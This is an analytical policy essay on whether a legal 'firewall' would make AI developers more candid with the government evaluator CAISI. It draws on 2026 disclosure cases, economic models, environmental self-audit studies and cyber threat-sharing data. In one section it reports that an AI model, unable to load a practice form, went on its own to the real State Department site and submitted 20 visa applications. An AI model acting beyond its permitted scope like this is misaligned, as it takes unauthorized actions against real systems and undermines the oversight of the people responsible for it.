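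METR's other reviews support the same conclusion. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise on the risks from AI agents inside the companies, and redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The heavy redactions came when the subject was how a company makes progress. The reviewers in that case also had much deeper access than Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, so the amount of secret material may explain part of the difference.

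A British parliamentary committee is now testing how much worry about competitors limits disclosure, by asking Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11. He argued that reasons not to publish the material don't justify refusing to show it privately to Parliament.

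The committee cannot fine Anthropic or write rules for it. If the company agrees to share the evidence under a confidentiality rule, that rule was the protection it needed. If it refuses, it may fear leaks or what the members would do after reading the evidence. A firewall would address only the second fear, and an American firewall would not cover a British committee anyway.

The cautious wording in August may also have had a legal motive. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, so admitting that it had crossed a threshold could prompt an official to check whether the company had followed its framework. But Anthropic soon made the admission in a setting with more legal risk. In its filing for a stock-market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in its amended filing of November 10,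 it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Securities law penalizes misleading statements to investors, which gives a company a reason to disclose. Anthropic's models had also improved since July, so the new wording may partly reflect new facts.

Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The decision remains unexplained, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split. Competitors would be interested in that figure, and journalists would be too if it was unflattering. METR acknowledges that it could later lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions, according to Bot Mutiny. CAISI depends on developers' goodwill in much the same way, and a firewall would not make it less dependent.

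### Anthropic reported itself to the State Department

If fear of the government keeps AI developers quiet, it should have kept Anthropic quiet in October 2026. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

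Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on October 8 and published an account the next day without naming the systems involved. No firewall was in force, so this is evidence that a developer can be candid without one. The evidence is not very strong, because the State Department already held the applications and could have traced them. By staying silent, the company would have risked a more damaging discovery.

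The leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called what had happened unauthorized and fraudulent use of government systems, as quoted in Wallstreetcn's *报道：Anthropic“欺诈性”使用政府系统，迫使白宫出台AI报告强制令*. They also announced that every AI company must disclose incidents involving its models immediately and repair any harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The word "fraudulent" has legal consequences, and another company's lawyer would notice that officials had applied it to a company that came forward voluntarily. If such reactions become normal, fear of regulators will become a more common reason for companies to stay silent.

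The announcement also leaves unclear whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. The task force described disclosure as a national security obligation but specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, as Aydogan reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). A few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices, according to Hoefer. A firewall limited to volunteered information might or might not protect a report that the White House has demanded but no statute requires, so the firewall's text should specify whether it covers such reports.

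In these cases, companies stayed silent more because of competitors and ignorance than because of regulators, so a firewall would have made little difference to some well-known delays. But the sample is skewed, since every case in it became public. It would not include a company that withheld a finding on its lawyer's advice and was never caught, so it can't show how often that happens.

Someone with access to developers, such as a congressional committee, could narrow that gap by asking each company for a list of findings that staff proposed to share with CAISI but were blocked from sharing. The list would include the date, the objector's job and the reason recorded at the time. If most of the objections came from lawyers worried about enforcement, the case for a firewall would be much stronger than it looks now. Objections from research managers worried about rivals would be a reason to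 tighten confidentiality.

### What the company scorecards measure

Two studies from 2025 score many companies at once, which avoids relying on a few famous incidents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on the eight promises they made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Four of them concern information sharing:

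- whether the company shares information with other companies
- whether it shares information with governments
- whether it takes part in a forum or other mechanism for sharing
- whether that forum shares information about risks.

A company scored a point when the researchers found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024. The average across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Membership may have helped them directly, because two of the indicators concern a forum.

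The scores do not measure candor toward an evaluator. A developer that sent CAISI every failed test but published nothing about it would get a zero for sharing with government, the same as one that sent nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof, and that some may lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with a government. They also suggest that companies may stay silent about how they protect model weights for security reasons. That area had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, which could reflect sensible secrecy, weak security or both.

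*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the commitments on catastrophic risk in 12 developers' published frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

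Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet, which was one of the weakest areas and bears directly on a firewall. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company may test more than its framework promises, but these scores suggest that not having looked for risks deserves as much attention as fear of regulators. Many of the frameworks also rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Under a law like SB-53, this vague wording helps the company because it makes violations harder to show. A firewall for information sent to CAISI would not change that incentive, because the framework is public.

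### Would developers believe a promise of non-use?

A firewall affects a company's decision only if the company expects the government to respect it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Conner recounts in *The Many Open Questions*. This was ten days after the executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The models returned on July 1.

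The order's implications for a firewall depend on what information officials used. If they used something that Anthropic had told CAISI, they did what a firewall is supposed to prevent. If they used public statements, intelligence or their own tests, a firewall would not have stopped the order. In either case, other developers now know that the department receiving their test results can take a model off the market. The CAISI clauses in the June draft and H.R. 9363 would reassure them only if "regulate" includes export controls, and neither text says so. Naming export controls in the clauses would make this clear, but it would also make an exception for emergencies more necessary.

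Developers also have reason to wonder who will read what they send. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI in the spring of 2026: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three CAISI officials due to move to the White House will report to them. Both men's offices advise the president on AI and security policy, though neither is a regulator in the usual sense. If a firewall restricted how officials used information but not who could read it, a company would have to trust that its email had no influence on the next order.

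The evidence for these arrangements is weaker than the headlines suggest. The account of staff reporting informally to the White House comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (AP). Critics in the AP's article, which ABC News carried, worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. If they are right, developers might become more candid because they would have less to fear from an evaluator that keeps bad news quiet, but the public would gain little from that candor. Other people told the AP that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

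Turnover makes an informal promise less reliable. The center's director lost his job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the acting director. A developer that relied on one director's word would have had to renegotiate with two successors in a year. Statutory protection would survive these changes, although the protection in H.R. 9363 would expire after five years.

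In their own requests, developers put little emphasis on restricting how shared data is used. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. White's letter to Parliament mentions an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with five principles for AI safety legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. In the letter, White defends the redactions on commercial grounds alone and does not offer to lift them in return for protection from regulators.

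## Predicting the effect: economic models and the test from environmental self-audits

Whether a firewall changes a company's decision depends on what else is at stake, and a short calculation shows how. Economic theory extends the calculation to companies that can write vague reports or avoid testing. In the 1990s, US states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to protect companies that audited their own pollution, and studies of those companies provide evidence from practice.

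### One bad finding in numbers

Take the company with the broken filter and put invented figures, in millions of dollars, on its choice:

- Telling CAISI brings a benefit of 2, such as help with testing the fix.
- Telling CAISI also has costs unrelated to regulators, such as staff time and the risk of a leak to rivals. These come to 1.
- The expected regulatory cost of telling is 5. This is the penalty multiplied by the chance that a regulator uses the email to impose it.
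- If the company keeps quiet and someone finds out, it loses 12. The probability of this is d.

Telling CAISI leaves the company 4 worse off (2 − 1 − 5), while silence leaves it 12d worse off on average, so it tells only if d is greater than 1/3. A firewall removes the regulatory loss of 5. Telling then leaves the company 1 better off, so it always tells.

Now suppose rivals would learn a lot from the finding about how the filter works, which raises the other costs from 1 to 6. Without a firewall, telling costs 9, and the company tells only if d is above 3/4. With a firewall, telling still costs 4, so d has to be above 1/3.

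| | Other costs of 1 | Other costs of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No firewall | Shares if d is above 1/3 | Shares if d is above 3/4 |
| Firewall | Always shares | Shares if d is above 1/3 |

In general, if B is the benefit of sharing, C the other costs, R the regulatory cost and P the loss from being found out, the company shares when d is greater than (C + R − B) / P. A firewall sets R to zero.

In the right-hand column, the firewall changes the company's behavior only when d is between 1/3 and 3/4. Below 1/3, the company stays silent with or without the firewall. Above 3/4, it would share even without the firewall, so the only result is the shield effect.

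Even within the range, regulators give something up under the firewall. If d is 1/2, someone would have exposed half of these findings without the company's help, and regulators could have acted on them. The argument that regulators give up nothing they would otherwise have had is much closer to the truth in the left-hand column, where the firewall brings in findings with a d below 1/3. So regulators gain more from a firewall, relative to what they give up, when a company has few other reasons to keep quiet. The delays and redactions of 2026 suggest that frontier developers often have strong reasons to do so, especially competition.

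### When a regulator can still find the flaw

The calculation assumes that nobody will use other evidence to punish the company for a failure it has already disclosed under a firewall. Neither CAISI clause guarantees this, because the attorney general can still test the public model herself.

Dividing the loss of 12 into 8 for the failure itself and 4 for hiding it relaxes the assumption. If the attorney general is equally likely to discover the failure whether or not the company tells CAISI, then under the firewall a company that tells now faces an expected loss of 8d, while one that stays silent still faces 12d.

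With other costs of 1, the company still always tells. With other costs of 6, telling costs 4 + 8d, which is less than 12d only if d is greater than 1. Since d is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the company never tells and the firewall has no effect. Fear of being found out pushes a company to share only to the extent that sharing removes that danger.

The email might also help the attorney general find the failure, for example if a CAISI official mentions it to her staff. If the email raises her chance of success by 25 percentage points, telling costs the company another 2. The company with other costs of 1, which always told in the simple version, now tells only if d is above 1/4. A ban on derivative use could remove the extra 2, but the company would still face the 8d from evidence she finds independently.

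### Silence and vague reports

An evaluator can sometimes learn from a failure to disclose. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom analyzed a seller who can prove the quality of a product but does not have to. A sensible buyer assumes that a seller who shows no proof has the worst possible product. Any seller with a better one therefore shows the proof, which makes the buyer's assumption correct.

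Milgrom's result requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information, and the seller to be able to disclose it with little burden. CAISI often doesn't know which tests a developer has run. And if every company's lawyer advises against sending test results, a developer's silence needn't mean its results are bad. A firewall would make legal advice a less plausible reason for silence, so Milgrom's result supports having one, provided the evaluator also knows which tests were run. Giving the evaluator a list of completed tests, without results, might increase candor as much as the firewall would.

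Milgrom's seller can stay silent but can't mislead. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied a sender whose statements the receiver can't check. They found that the sender's messages become vaguer as the two sides' aims diverge, and carry no information if the aims differ enough.

Suppose, as in their standard example, that severity is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the company always wants CAISI to believe a failure is 0.05 less severe than it is. The company can then credibly use at most three grades: "minor" for 0 to 0.53, "moderate" for 0.53 to 0.87, and "severe" for anything higher. If the company wants CAISI to underestimate severity by 0.25 or more, it can't credibly use even two grades.

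A firewall should narrow the gap, because a finding of "severe" no longer leads to a penalty, but it won't close it, because the company still wants to launch in three weeks. This problem doesn't affect claims that CAISI can check by repeating the test, such as 12 failures in 30 tries.

Another reason to hide information is what economists call the "ratchet effect". A Soviet factory manager who exceeded this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so managers held back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole formalized the problem in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). A developer that shows CAISI an unusually good safeguard might worry that it will become the legal minimum, and one that reports a new danger might worry that the report will lead to a new rule. A firewall that covers rulemaking helps these developers, but a safe harbor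 does not, because it only reduces penalties and neither developer has broken any law.

### How large a discount a company needs

If the company has broken the law, a firewall may be more generous than necessary. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled a regulator that catches only some violators. In their scheme, violators who turn themselves in pay about as much as the penalty they could have expected if they had stayed quiet. The expected penalty for breaking the law therefore stays about the same, and the regulator saves the cost of tracking these violators down.

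In the filter example, let d be 1/4 and the other costs be 1. Silence costs the company 3 on average, so it will tell CAISI if doing so costs less than 3, which means a regulatory cost below 4. A safe harbor that reduced the regulatory cost from 5 to 3.9 would be enough. A firewall reduces it to zero, so a failure that used to cost the company 3 now costs it nothing, and the company has less reason to build a good filter. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) describes a similar result by Robert Innes, in which rewards for reporting lead to more repairs but can reduce the care companies take to prevent harm.

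The safe harbor's advantage shrinks when regulators are unlikely to find the failure. If d is 1/20, silence costs the company only 0.6, so it discloses only if the regulatory cost falls below 1.6. The safe harbor must then forgive about two-thirds of the regulatory cost, while the firewall gives up little that regulators would otherwise have collected.

Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning therefore favors a safe harbor for failures that outsiders could discover, such as a weak filter on a public model. A firewall is easier to justify for internal matters, such as early results on an unreleased model, because an attorney general would rarely learn of them otherwise.

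### Whether the company looks at all

All of this assumes the company already knows about the failure. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that must pay for an audit to learn whether they are breaking the law. An audit leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make a violation easier to prove. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that ordinary fines therefore lead companies to audit too little.

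Their paper includes an example in which the regulator catches 30% of violations at companies that have audited and 15% at companies that haven't. At those rates, if a violation does $100 of harm, the fine must be $333 so that a company that knows about the violation expects to pay $100 and has the right incentive to fix it. But a company that hasn't audited expects to pay only $50.

If the repair costs $70, an audit that led to it would benefit the public by $30, minus the cost of the audit. But the company would have to spend $70 to avoid an expected fine of $50, so it doesn't audit. If the repair costs $120, it isn't worth making, but the audit would still double the expected fine from $50 to $100. Both effects discourage the audit, but public debate had concentrated on the extra risk of getting caught and overlooked the company's weak reward for finding something it could fix.

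Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine companies less if they looked, even if they didn't disclose or repair what they found. A regulator usually can't observe how hard a company looked, but it does know how it caught the company. In the example, revealing documents play a part in 70% of cases against companies that audited and only 20% of cases against those that didn't. A fine of one and a third times the harm when there is a document, and eight times the harm when there isn't, makes both kinds of company expect to pay exactly the harm they caused. (The paper prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but the sums only work with one and a third.)

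This reverses normal practice, in which a memo proving that the company knew makes the penalty worse. For the filter, it would mean that an attorney general could use the company's own test log but would have to ask for a smaller penalty because of it. That is closer to a safe harbor than to a firewall, since the regulator can still use the evidence.

The CAISI clauses are less help to a company that avoids running a test for fear of the results, because a regulator could probably still demand the test log on the company's own servers. A lawyer who advised against the test because of what the log might show would have little reason to change that advice.

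Replacing voluntary sharing with a legal duty could also reduce testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2012) compares the two. A duty to disclose gives consumers more of what companies already know, but companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep quiet about bad results. The extra knowledge can be worth more than the lost disclosures. The difference disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careful. Where liability is weaker, the result supports keeping some disclosure voluntary, and a firewall is one way to encourage it. It also suggests that a mandatory report works better alongside a duty to run particular tests, so that a company can't avoid the report by avoiding the test.

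### What polluters were offered

Environmental law put some of these ideas into practice. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known about the violations without the company's review. Other companies noticed, and business groups lobbied for protection.

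They got three kinds, which correspond roughly to the choices in AI:

| Protection | What it gave the company | Nearest equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State audit privilege | Regulators could not use the audit report as evidence, though they could prove the violation in other ways | A firewall against direct use |
| State immunity | No penalty for violations that the company reported and corrected | A very generous safe harbor |
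| EPA Audit Policy, from 1995 | No punitive fine if the company met nine conditions | A strict safe harbor |

In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) count 22 states that enacted immunity and 24 that enacted privilege, including 20 that enacted both. Another 17 adopted only a policy modeled on the EPA's.

The EPA's conditions included disclosure within 21 days of discovery (before 2000, within 10 days), correction within 60 days, and no repeat of a recent violation. The company also had to find the problem through a systematic audit or similar program. If it met every condition except the audit requirement, the EPA waived 75% of the punitive fine instead of all of it. The EPA still collected whatever money the company had saved by breaking the rules, so that nobody could profit by violating the law and then confessing. The policy was a guideline for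 the agency's staff, and companies could not enforce it.

The EPA objected to the more generous state laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that passed them. A company had to consider whether its state's promise would last before relying on it, as a developer would with a firewall that expires.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, mainly because an environmental agency both receives the disclosure and imposes the penalty. A company might be more open with an evaluator such as CAISI under the same protection. Environmental agencies also inspected facilities themselves. In 2001 they inspected only about 3% of hazardous-waste facilities but found violations at roughly a third of those. No regulator routinely inspects AI companies in this way, so d is probably lower for many of the developers' internal findings.

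### Companies mostly disclosed paperwork violations

The EPA cited high participation as proof of success. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what the companies had disclosed.

One study compared 137 cases under the EPA's Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999, involving about 3,400 self-disclosed violations, with violations the EPA found through normal enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA found. Of the 600 disclosed violations the EPA highlighted in one newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

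A reporting failure can be serious if it conceals a dangerous chemical, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines, using the amounts the EPA proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 per violation for disclosed cases and $17,800 for the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. Cases that went to court averaged $527,236. Disclosed violations usually drew lower fines even when the companies had broken the same section of the same law. About half of the EPA's ordinary records listed no fine, but counting those as zero did not change the conclusion.

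The policy excluded violations that had caused serious harm, which explains some of this, since the worst cases could not have appeared among the disclosures. Pfaff and Sanchirico point to the discount as another likely cause. A company gains by reporting only if the punitive share of the fine is greater than its chance of escaping detection. If it thinks that chance is 90%, the punitive share has to be over 90%. GTE's was 98%, because only $52,264 of its potential fine of more than $2.4 million represented what it had saved by skipping paperwork. A company that has put off buying pollution equipment has saved much more, and the EPA would still collect those savings. Reporting illegal emissions could also help private plaintiffs sue.

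They also suggest, more cautiously, that some companies may have confessed to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. A firewall that covered all findings would avoid the bias caused by the EPA's discount, but companies could still face private lawsuits and could still use small disclosures to distract from large problems.

### Did enforcement pressure bring in reports?

In the calculation, a company becomes more willing to share as d rises. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) tested this with a large dataset on the Audit Policy. It found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed.

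Stafford's results support the same conclusion. She studied about 631,000 facilities covered by hazardous-waste rules, 325 of which disclosed an environmental violation in 2001. Facilities that regulators had inspected in more of the previous five years were more likely to disclose.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared 551 companies that had used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy. The comparison group may explain the difference, because every company in it had already attracted a regulator's attention, so the study could not easily detect the effect of that attention. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, it found that companies mostly disclosed reporting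 violations. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

On balance I would expect pressure to matter, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

If it does, a firewall works best when regulators can still find violations on their own. A clause broad enough to block independent investigations would lower d and remove one of the main reasons to share.

Stafford also compared the state laws. A typical facility had about a 0.02% chance of disclosing in a given year, and state immunity roughly doubled that chance. A state policy modeled on the EPA's had a smaller positive effect. Privilege, the protection most like a firewall, had no detectable effect. Stafford argues that privilege makes auditing less risky but doesn't reward a company for disclosing what it finds. However, the immunity effect was no longer statistically significant when she looked only at the roughly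 35,000 facilities that generate the most waste.

None of these studies could observe violations that companies did not disclose. A facility with nothing to disclose looks the same in Stafford's data as one hiding a leak, so a higher disclosure rate could mean more candor or more violations.

### What happened after companies disclosed

Companies that disclosed also got fewer inspections, which the EPA had never formally promised. Stafford estimated that disclosing in 2001 cut a facility's chance of inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with a recent violation on its record, the chance fell from about 15% to less than 0.1%.

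That is a large reward for admitting what may have been a paperwork violation. Stafford points out that a company could use the break from inspections to commit more serious violations, although so few facilities disclosed that the overall damage would have been small. In a theoretical paper, Stafford (2008) showed that lenient treatment of companies that report themselves increases audits and disclosure of accidental violations, but under reasonable conditions it can also replace deliberate compliance.

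Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators therefore had some grounds for inspecting them less.

An earlier version, Toffel and Short (2008), found clear improvement after disclosure only among facilities with clean records. It measured toxic releases from abnormal events, such as spills and ruptured tanks, at facilities under the Clean Air Act. Regulators did not clearly relax their scrutiny of disclosing facilities with poor records. Stafford had found the biggest drop in inspections at facilities with poor records, but she studied a different law and only one year of disclosures.

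Facilities choose whether to disclose, so those that improved may have had managers who were already cleaning up. Disclosure would then be a sign of good management rather than its cause. Toffel and Short argue that disclosure can be such a sign only if it has a downside for the company, since careless companies could otherwise disclose too. A firewall reduces that downside, so it may bring CAISI more reports while making each one weaker evidence that the sender is trustworthy.

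### Privilege and immunity had opposite effects on pollution

Guerrero and Innes avoided the problem of hidden violations by measuring pollution instead of disclosures. They compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states before and after states changed their laws, using data from 1989 to 2003. They controlled for national trends and for lasting differences between industries in each state.

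Privilege reduced emissions by about 8% to 16% of the sample average, depending on the statistical method. Complete immunity raised them by about 5% to 12%. EPA-style policies tended to reduce emissions, most clearly when they covered only small businesses. The authors' explanation is that protection encourages companies to look for problems, but removing the whole penalty also removes much of the reason to prevent them. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

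The separate estimates for privilege and immunity are less reliable than they look. Since 20 states had both, separating their effects depends heavily on the six states that had only one and any that adopted the two at different times. States also chose their own laws, and a state that passed a privilege law may have changed its environmental policy in other ways. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested in 2000 that the EPA try different versions of its policy in different regions, which would have given a cleaner test.

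If both results are right, privilege reduced pollution without leading more companies to report violations. Companies may have audited more and fixed the violations they found without reporting them. The public would still have benefited, but an evaluator counting disclosures would have concluded that the law had failed. A CAISI firewall is unlikely to have the same effect, because the CAISI clauses protect only what a company sends. Audit privilege protected a company's internal report whether or not the company sent it to the government.

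## Checking the record: cyber threat sharing since 2015

US states adopted different environmental audit laws, so researchers could compare them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), the closest model for the CAISI clauses, took effect nationwide at once, so its effects are harder to isolate. But inspectors have counts of what passed through its main channel from 2017 to 2024, and Congress let the Act and its protections lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

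### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat or a security weakness, such as a piece of malware or the internet address an attacker is using. A defensive measure is a tool or technique for detecting or stopping an attack, such as a rule that blocks that address. The company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

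Companies that follow these rules get a package of protections, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024):

- Private companies are immune from lawsuits over the sharing, provided they go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or another approved route.
- Competitors can exchange indicators and help each other with an attack without violating federal antitrust law.
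- FOIA and its state equivalents do not apply to the information.
- The company keeps its trade secrets and any legal privilege in what it shared.
- No federal, state, tribal or local government may use the information "to regulate, including through an enforcement action".

The last of these, in 6 U.S.C. 1504(d)(5)(D), is the firewall. It covers a company's "lawful activity" and anything the company does under mandatory standards. Because of the word "lawful," a regulator could argue that the firewall does not protect a company that broke the law. The part about mandatory standards probably helps industries with compulsory security rules, such as electricity. But a state attorney general with a false-advertising case could argue that neither part applies.

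Under an exception to the bar, a regulator with specific authority over cybersecurity may use shared information to inform its regulations. For example, if several pipeline operators reported break-ins through the same kind of remote login, the agency responsible for pipeline cybersecurity could require stronger logins from every operator, but it couldn't fine an operator based on that operator's own report. Congress meant this as a narrow exception that would let regulators understand current threats. The CAISI clause in the June draft has no such exception.

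The 2015 Act also provides that information the government obtained before the Act's end date stays protected afterward, as the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023) notes. Neither CAISI clause gives a company that assurance.

### Most indicators describe an attacker, not the company

In a typical indicator, a company might report that an internet address has been probing its website for an unpatched flaw. Congress wanted this kind of technical material. The Senate committee behind the Act wrote that the definition covers attackers' techniques and malware, "not sensitive personal and business information". Automated sharing narrows the content further, because the standard format consists of fields for data such as addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of files.

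A company that sends such an indicator admits very little, because the wrongdoing was someone else's. But the email about the broken filter describes a failure in the company's own product.

Some indicators come closer to that email. The guidance gives the example of a software publisher that shares a vulnerability it has found in its own software. But the Act protects only what is necessary to describe the vulnerability. The method of triggering it would qualify, but probably not an account of when the engineers found it, why they shipped the product anyway and what the sales team told customers. An attorney general would want that account for a deception case, and an evaluator would want parts of it to judge how well the company manages risk.

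The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically address AI, so an AI developer could not be sure that a trick for getting past a model's filter counts as an indicator. The Act's record therefore shows how companies respond when they have little to admit, which is an easier case than the one a CAISI firewall has to handle.

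### Automated Indicator Sharing, 2016 to 2024

DHS launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out the Act. The service is free and voluntary, and lets participants' computers exchange indicators in real time. The federal cybersecurity agency, which shares the initials CISA with the Act, runs it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) has the longest series of figures. The indicator counts include defensive measures.

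| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

The total number of participants almost tripled by 2020 and then fell by about two-thirds. The number of indicators shared rose sevenfold between 2017 and 2020, fell almost to zero, and then rose again. The Act and its protections were in force throughout, so something else must explain most of these changes.

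At its peak, AIS had only 252 participants outside the federal government. Some were state and local governments, foreign partners and industry sharing groups, so the number of individual companies was smaller. But a sharing group can pass on data from many members, and companies also share by email, in meetings and through other programs. The Energy Department has its own exchange with utilities, and US Cyber Command had partnerships with at least 12 companies in 2021 and 2022. A company that left AIS may have kept sharing elsewhere.

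The indicator counts are an even poorer guide to what companies disclose because, according to the Congressional Research Service, AIS mainly carries indicators from government agencies. Companies had very little to do with the 2022 drop, although the table's last column alone could suggest that they became far more open in 2020 and far more secretive in 2022.

### One agency caused most of the 93% fall

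The number of indicators fell from 12.04 million in 2020 to 0.81 million in 2022, so the widely reported 93% drop is correct. The main cause was that a single federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped supplying them. It had "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The inspector general did not name the agency, and CISA would not explain.

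The figures for the separate feeds within AIS confirm this. The federal feed shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, as reported in FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. That is a loss of 9.07 million, and the whole system lost 9.08 million that year. Everything outside the federal feed went from about 404,000 indicators to about 396,000, a drop of only 2%. (The inspector general's 2025 report puts the fall in the federal feed at 99%, but these figures work out to 96%.)

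The agency's departure accounts for about four-fifths of the two-year fall. The rest came in 2021, when the number of participants fell by half. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting or keeping them. CISA also stopped promoting AIS in May 2022, and at least one major organization found out about the service only through its own research. But promotion stopped too late to explain the 2021 losses. CISA gave no reason for the decision, and the inspectors were unable to interview the senior executives who could have explained it.

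The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided, coming mostly from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to the federal feed (83% of that feed) and more than 4 million to the public one (89%). If it sent the same indicators to both, the total counts them twice. Without this platform, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million, which could still be double the 2023 figure.

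The platform is a private business, so in this case a company did at least share more. But it was sharing evidence of attacks on its customers, and it joined more than eight years after the firewall took effect. Its effect on the total shows how much a single contributor can change the number of reports. The same would be true at CAISI, which deals with only a handful of frontier developers. If one of them connected an automated feed of test results, the number of reports could rise a thousandfold without anyone admitting anything embarrassing.

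### Were the indicators useful?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. It based this mostly on agencies having written the required policies and built the required tools. GAO also credited the Act with giving those outside government a ready way to share threat data. But DHS was already working on AIS under older powers, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the system might have existed anyway. Neither body estimated what companies would have shared without the Act.

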